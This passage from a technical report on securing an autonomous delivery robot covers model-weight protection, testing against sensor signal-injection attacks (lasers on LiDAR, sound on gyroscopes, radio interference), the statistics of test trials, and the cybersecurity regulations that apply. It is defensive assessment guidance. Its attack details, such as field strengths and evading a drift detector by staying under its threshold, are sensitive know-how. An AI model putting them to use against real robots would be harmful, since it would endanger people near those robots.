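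The right response to an alarm depends on what the robot is doing. During startup, the computer can restart and withhold the decryption key, since the robot isn't moving. If the robot is driving, an immediate restart would leave the wheels without commands. The motor drives should first bring the robot to a controlled stop, and the computer can then save its memory for investigation and reload the weights.

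### An order of priority for the delivery robot

The order below is for a company that runs its own robots and can spare about 10 milliseconds per control cycle.

| Priority | Measure | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Secure boot, locked debug ports and no shared passwords | harder repairs |
| 2 | Check of all weights before driving and in small portions afterwards | about 3 ms per cycle |
| 3 | Encrypted storage with a separate key for each robot, and early deletion of images | slower startup |
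| 4 | Error-correcting memory and glitch detection, if the computer supports them | less usable memory, false stops |
| 5 | Random layer versions for a few valuable layers | possibly several times the running time |

The first measure ranks highest because it closes the easiest routes to theft and sabotage without slowing the robot's driving. Weight checks rank above encryption because corrupted weights can lead to injury, whereas a stolen model costs money. The checks also catch ordinary memory faults, so they are worthwhile even if nobody attacks the robot. Deleting images that the robot no longer needs takes fewer resources than any form of encryption and keeps them from a thief who gets past every other defence.

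If the company sells its robots, encrypted storage should move up to second, because buyers have unlimited time to look for the model file. The fifth measure is unnecessary for a deep 16-bit network, which existing power attacks can't copy in full. The measure might be worth testing if the company's only secret is a small set of 8-bit weights added to a public model, but Kurian and colleagues tested it on an Edge TPU with image networks, not on an edge GPU running a robot policy. Masking the whole network in software would exceed the time limit, and masking it in hardware would require a new chip that might use several times as much battery power.

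## Testing whether the defences hold

A defence that stops one attack in a laboratory may still fail against a slightly different signal, on another robot of the same type, or against someone who knows how the defence works. Before calling the delivery robot protected, its owner needs tests of the finished machine against an attacker whose abilities are specified and who can adapt. Those tests have to measure where the robot ends up as well as whether an alarm sounded.

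### A claim that a test can disprove

A testable claim about LiDAR attacks would be that an attacker with a portable laser, a published procedure and five minutes beside the route cannot make the robot hit a stationary obstacle, by day or night. The attacker's resources come from the earlier threat ranking. The claim that a robot is "secure against LiDAR attacks" is too vague to test.

A claim that a defence works should specify the physical harm it prevents. A detector that recognises every attack after two seconds has a perfect detection rate, but a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels 3 metres in that time. Feng and colleagues suggest injecting faults and measuring how often and how quickly the robot's fallback routines succeed, and how fast its hardware interlocks respond.

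### What accuracy and compatibility tests miss

Accuracy tests leave out unwanted signals altogether. Electromagnetic compatibility tests include some, but these represent ordinary interference and include neither light nor sound.

Strength is one difference. At a distance of r metres, a transmitter with power P and antenna gain G produces a field of roughly

E = √(30·P·G)/r volts per metre.

A 20-watt transmitter with an antenna gain of 1 produces about 49 volts per metre at a distance of half a metre. Industrial equipment commonly has to withstand 10 volts per metre in testing. The formula is only approximate this close to an antenna, but an attacker beside the robot can clearly exceed the test level.

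A robot can pass IEC 61000-4-3, a common test of immunity to radio waves, and still be vulnerable to attack. The test allows frequency steps of 1%, or 7.5 MHz near 750 MHz, so it can miss a narrow response that falls between two steps. It also uses a standard modulated tone, which doesn't imitate a servo's command pulses. Finally, the manufacturer decides how much error is acceptable. If it accepts a false reading of 1 degree a second, a gyroscope can pass with an error large enough to steer the robot off course.

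Testing sensors only before assembly can also miss problems that appear once they are installed. Xiao and colleagues learned from developers that some motion sensors gave wrong readings because of where they sat on a motherboard that had its own resonances. They also suggest that a robot's own motors might produce sound that disturbs its sensors, though nobody has shown this. The assessor should therefore test the assembled robot, with its motors both on and off.

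### Sweeping the settings

A test at a few fixed points can easily miss a narrow weakness. If a gyroscope responds to sound only within a 50 Hz band somewhere between 19 and 29 kHz, test tones spaced 1,000 Hz apart have about a 5% chance of landing in that band. Spacing the tones 25 Hz apart guarantees that at least one will, and playing all 401 of them for five seconds each takes about 33 minutes.

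Testing three strengths and four directions would increase the time to almost seven hours. The assessor can save time by sweeping all frequencies at full strength, then varying the other settings only where the sensor responded. However, an alarm may catch a strong signal and miss a weak one, so a few weaker sweeps are a sensible check. Repeating the test at another temperature is also sensible, because temperature can shift the resonance.

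### Letting the attacker adapt

Testers should receive the design, the alarm thresholds and a spare robot, and then try to cause as much harm as possible without triggering an alarm. The cumulative-sum check on the gyroscope would detect every attack in a fixed test that used a strong false turn, but a tester who knew how much drift the check allows would choose a drift just below that limit. The test report should therefore give the largest undetected deviation alongside the detection rate.

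An adapted removal attack also got past pulse fingerprinting, a LiDAR defence. No test can cover every attack, so the test report should also state the testers' skills, equipment and time. For example, stating that two specialists failed in two weeks helps readers judge how strong the evidence is.

### What the report should contain

Banerjee and colleagues wrote their guidance for chip designers, but most of it also applies to a whole robot. They point out that a failed attack doesn't validate a defence if the testers carried out the attack badly, so they recommend first showing that the attack works with the defence switched off. If a robot has several defences, they want results for each one and for the combination.

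Testers can also use the unprotected result to work out how many trials they need. Suppose a LiDAR attack makes the unprotected robot hit a dummy bin in 12% of runs. Even with a useless defence, the robot would have about an 8% chance of completing 20 runs without a collision, since 0.88²⁰ ≈ 0.08. With 60 runs, that chance falls below 0.1%.

Banerjee and colleagues consider far fewer than a million traces too few for power measurements, because even an affordable oscilloscope can record more than that. They accept a defence that fails after a large number of traces, provided its designers report the failure and weigh the benefit against the cost. They also ask for the voltage, clock frequency and temperature during each measurement, and for a clear separation between measured and simulated results.

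### What 60 clean trials prove

If an attack succeeds with probability p in each independent trial, it fails in all n trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound after n trials without a success:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If an attack fails in all 60 trials, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is 4.9%. The attack may never work, but the test can't rule out a success rate of nearly one in twenty. Lowering the bound to 1% takes 299 trials without a success. A single success in 60 trials raises the bound to 7.7%, and stopping the test early or discarding the successful run as a fluke would make the bound invalid.

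The bound applies only to the attack and conditions tested. If the assessor spreads 60 trials over 60 frequencies and one frequency works, the average success rate is under 2%, but an attacker would use that frequency every time. The assessor should therefore base the bound on repeated trials of the worst attack that the sweep and the adaptive testers found.

The same arithmetic applies to false alarms. If the robot drives for 60 hours without a false stop, the upper bound on the false-stop rate is about 3/60 per hour, or one every 20 hours. For 500 robots working ten hours a day, that could still mean 250 false stops a day.

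### One robot is not a fleet

Sixty trials on one robot all test the same sensor, cable and solder joints. If 10% of the fleet has a badly fitted shield, testing one randomly chosen robot will miss the problem 90% of the time. The company would have to test 29 robots for a 95% chance of including at least one with the fault.

A standard correction estimates how many independent trials a set of repeated trials is worth:

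n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)·ρ).

Here m is the number of trials per robot, and ρ measures how similar one robot's results are, from 0 (no more alike than results from different robots) to 1 (always the same). The table assumes ρ = 0.5 and no successful attacks.

| 60 trials divided among | Equivalent independent trials | Upper bound for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 60 robots, one trial each | 60 | 5% |
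| 6 robots, ten trials each | 11 | 24% |
| 1 robot, 60 trials | 2 | 78% |

These figures are rough, because an assessor can't estimate ρ from trials that all had the same result. Robots from different production batches give better evidence than robots from the same batch. A company that can't spare many robots can run the full test on a few and a short sweep on the rest.

### Dividing the work with simulation

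Hardware tests show how a signal affects a sensor. Simulation can then repeat that effect across thousands of routes, speeds and obstacles, and in collisions too dangerous to stage. Banerjee and colleagues want the main results to come from real measurements, with simulation used for early design work and for cases nobody has built.

The simulated attack has to match the physical one in how its successes are spread across scans and runs, as well as in its average success rate. Suppose a laser hides a bin from the LiDAR in 90% of scans, and the robot hits the bin if five scans in a row miss it. If the simulation hides the bin independently in each scan, with a probability of 90%, all five scans miss it 59% of the time. If the real laser hides the bin throughout nine runs in ten and has no effect in the tenth, all five miss it 90% of the time.

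An assessor should therefore compare the size of the errors, how long they last and how often the detector fails, at distances and in lighting that were not used to tune the simulation. The assessor should then do a few complete physical runs, because the simulations of camera attacks on robot arms greatly underestimated some real failures.

Regulators are also working on the credibility of tests. UN News (2026) reports that new international rules for automated driving require test environments, including virtual tools, to meet strict credibility criteria. Points that still need agreement include uncertainties, safety margins and credibility levels, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026), a record of a May workshop on using virtual tests more widely.

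### What the rules require

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) is the main cybersecurity rule for road vehicles. The manufacturer must assess the risks and test its security measures, and the approval authority then checks a sample of those measures on a real vehicle. The authority concentrates on risks that the manufacturer's assessment rates as high, so if the manufacturer underrates sensor attacks, the authority may run few tests of them.

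The regulation's list of threats includes false GNSS messages, interference with sensors, and a magnet used to deceive a Hall sensor on the gearbox, though it doesn't use the term "signal injection". The matching remedies are less specific. For sensor interference, the regulation calls for security controls on "systems that have remote access", which would not stop a laser. For the magnet, it calls for measures against unauthorised access. Elsewhere it suggests comparing data from different sources, which suits these attacks better. If a listed remedy is insufficient, manufacturers must find another.

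ISO/SAE 21434, the source of the points scale for ranking attackers, describes an engineering process and doesn't prescribe any technology. UNECE mentions it only in a footnote, as an example of what approval staff need to know. Manufacturers widely use it to meet UN R155, according to *UN R155 compliance*, a guide from the security vendor VicOne. Suppliers can't obtain approval under the regulation themselves, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, so the buyer of a LiDAR has to put security requirements into the contract.

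The Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), will apply to most robots sold in the EU from 20 January 2027. It excludes road vehicles and aircraft but covers companies that build machines for their own use. Control systems must withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that could create a hazard, and external radiation must not interfere with the machine. These requirements plausibly cover attacks with a laser or a radio transmitter, although the regulation names neither and sets no test levels.

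The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers products that connect to a device or network, but exempts some, including road vehicles. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026, and most other duties begin on 11 December 2027. The act requires regular security testing and protection of data from manipulation, but doesn't mention false physical signals at a sensor.

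Robot safety standards deal mainly with accidents. IEC 61508 concerns random hardware failures and systematic faults, and an attack timed for the worst moment is neither. ISO/TS 15066 limits the force and pressure of contact between robots and people, and assessors can use those limits to measure harm. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 added requirements for cybersecurity where it affects safety, but the standard covers only industrial robots, so it doesn't apply to a delivery robot on a pavement.

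A UN regulation on automated driving is also close to adoption. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft to participating countries on 30 July 2026 and will treat it as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the draft relies more on safety management, a documented safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests. Compliance with any of these rules is therefore weak evidence that a robot withstands a particular signal, and the robot's owner still has to set the limits.

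### Accepting the robot and reopening the assessment

The company could accept its delivery robot for service if it passes these checks:

| Check | Condition for acceptance |
|---|---|
| Claim | names the attacker, equipment, time, conditions and harm |
| Baseline | the attack works with the defence off |
| Coverage | sweeps of the assembled robot include every signal its sensors could plausibly respond to |
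| Adaptation | testers who know the defences fail to cause the stated harm within the agreed time |
| Outcome | no collisions in at least 60 runs of the worst attack, across several robots, with the fleet bound stated |
| Backup | the emergency stop works while the main computer commands full speed |
| False stops | the upper bound is low enough for the whole fleet |
| Simulation | results match physical tests that played no part in tuning |

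A pass applies only to the version the assessor tested. UNECE requires vehicle manufacturers to report changes that affect cybersecurity and to confirm at least once a year that their protections still work. A robot company can follow the same routine and repeat the relevant tests sooner when something changes.

| Reason to reopen | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New sensor revision or firmware | sweeps and timing measurements for that sensor |
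| Different cable route, enclosure or circuit board | radio and sound tests on the assembled robot |
| Retrained model or new fusion settings | complete runs with the worst known attacks |
| Published attack on a similar part, or cheaper equipment | feasibility score and adaptive test |
| Repeated unexplained alarms in one place | log review and tests at that location |
| Sale of robots to customers | tests of debug ports, startup glitches and model theft |
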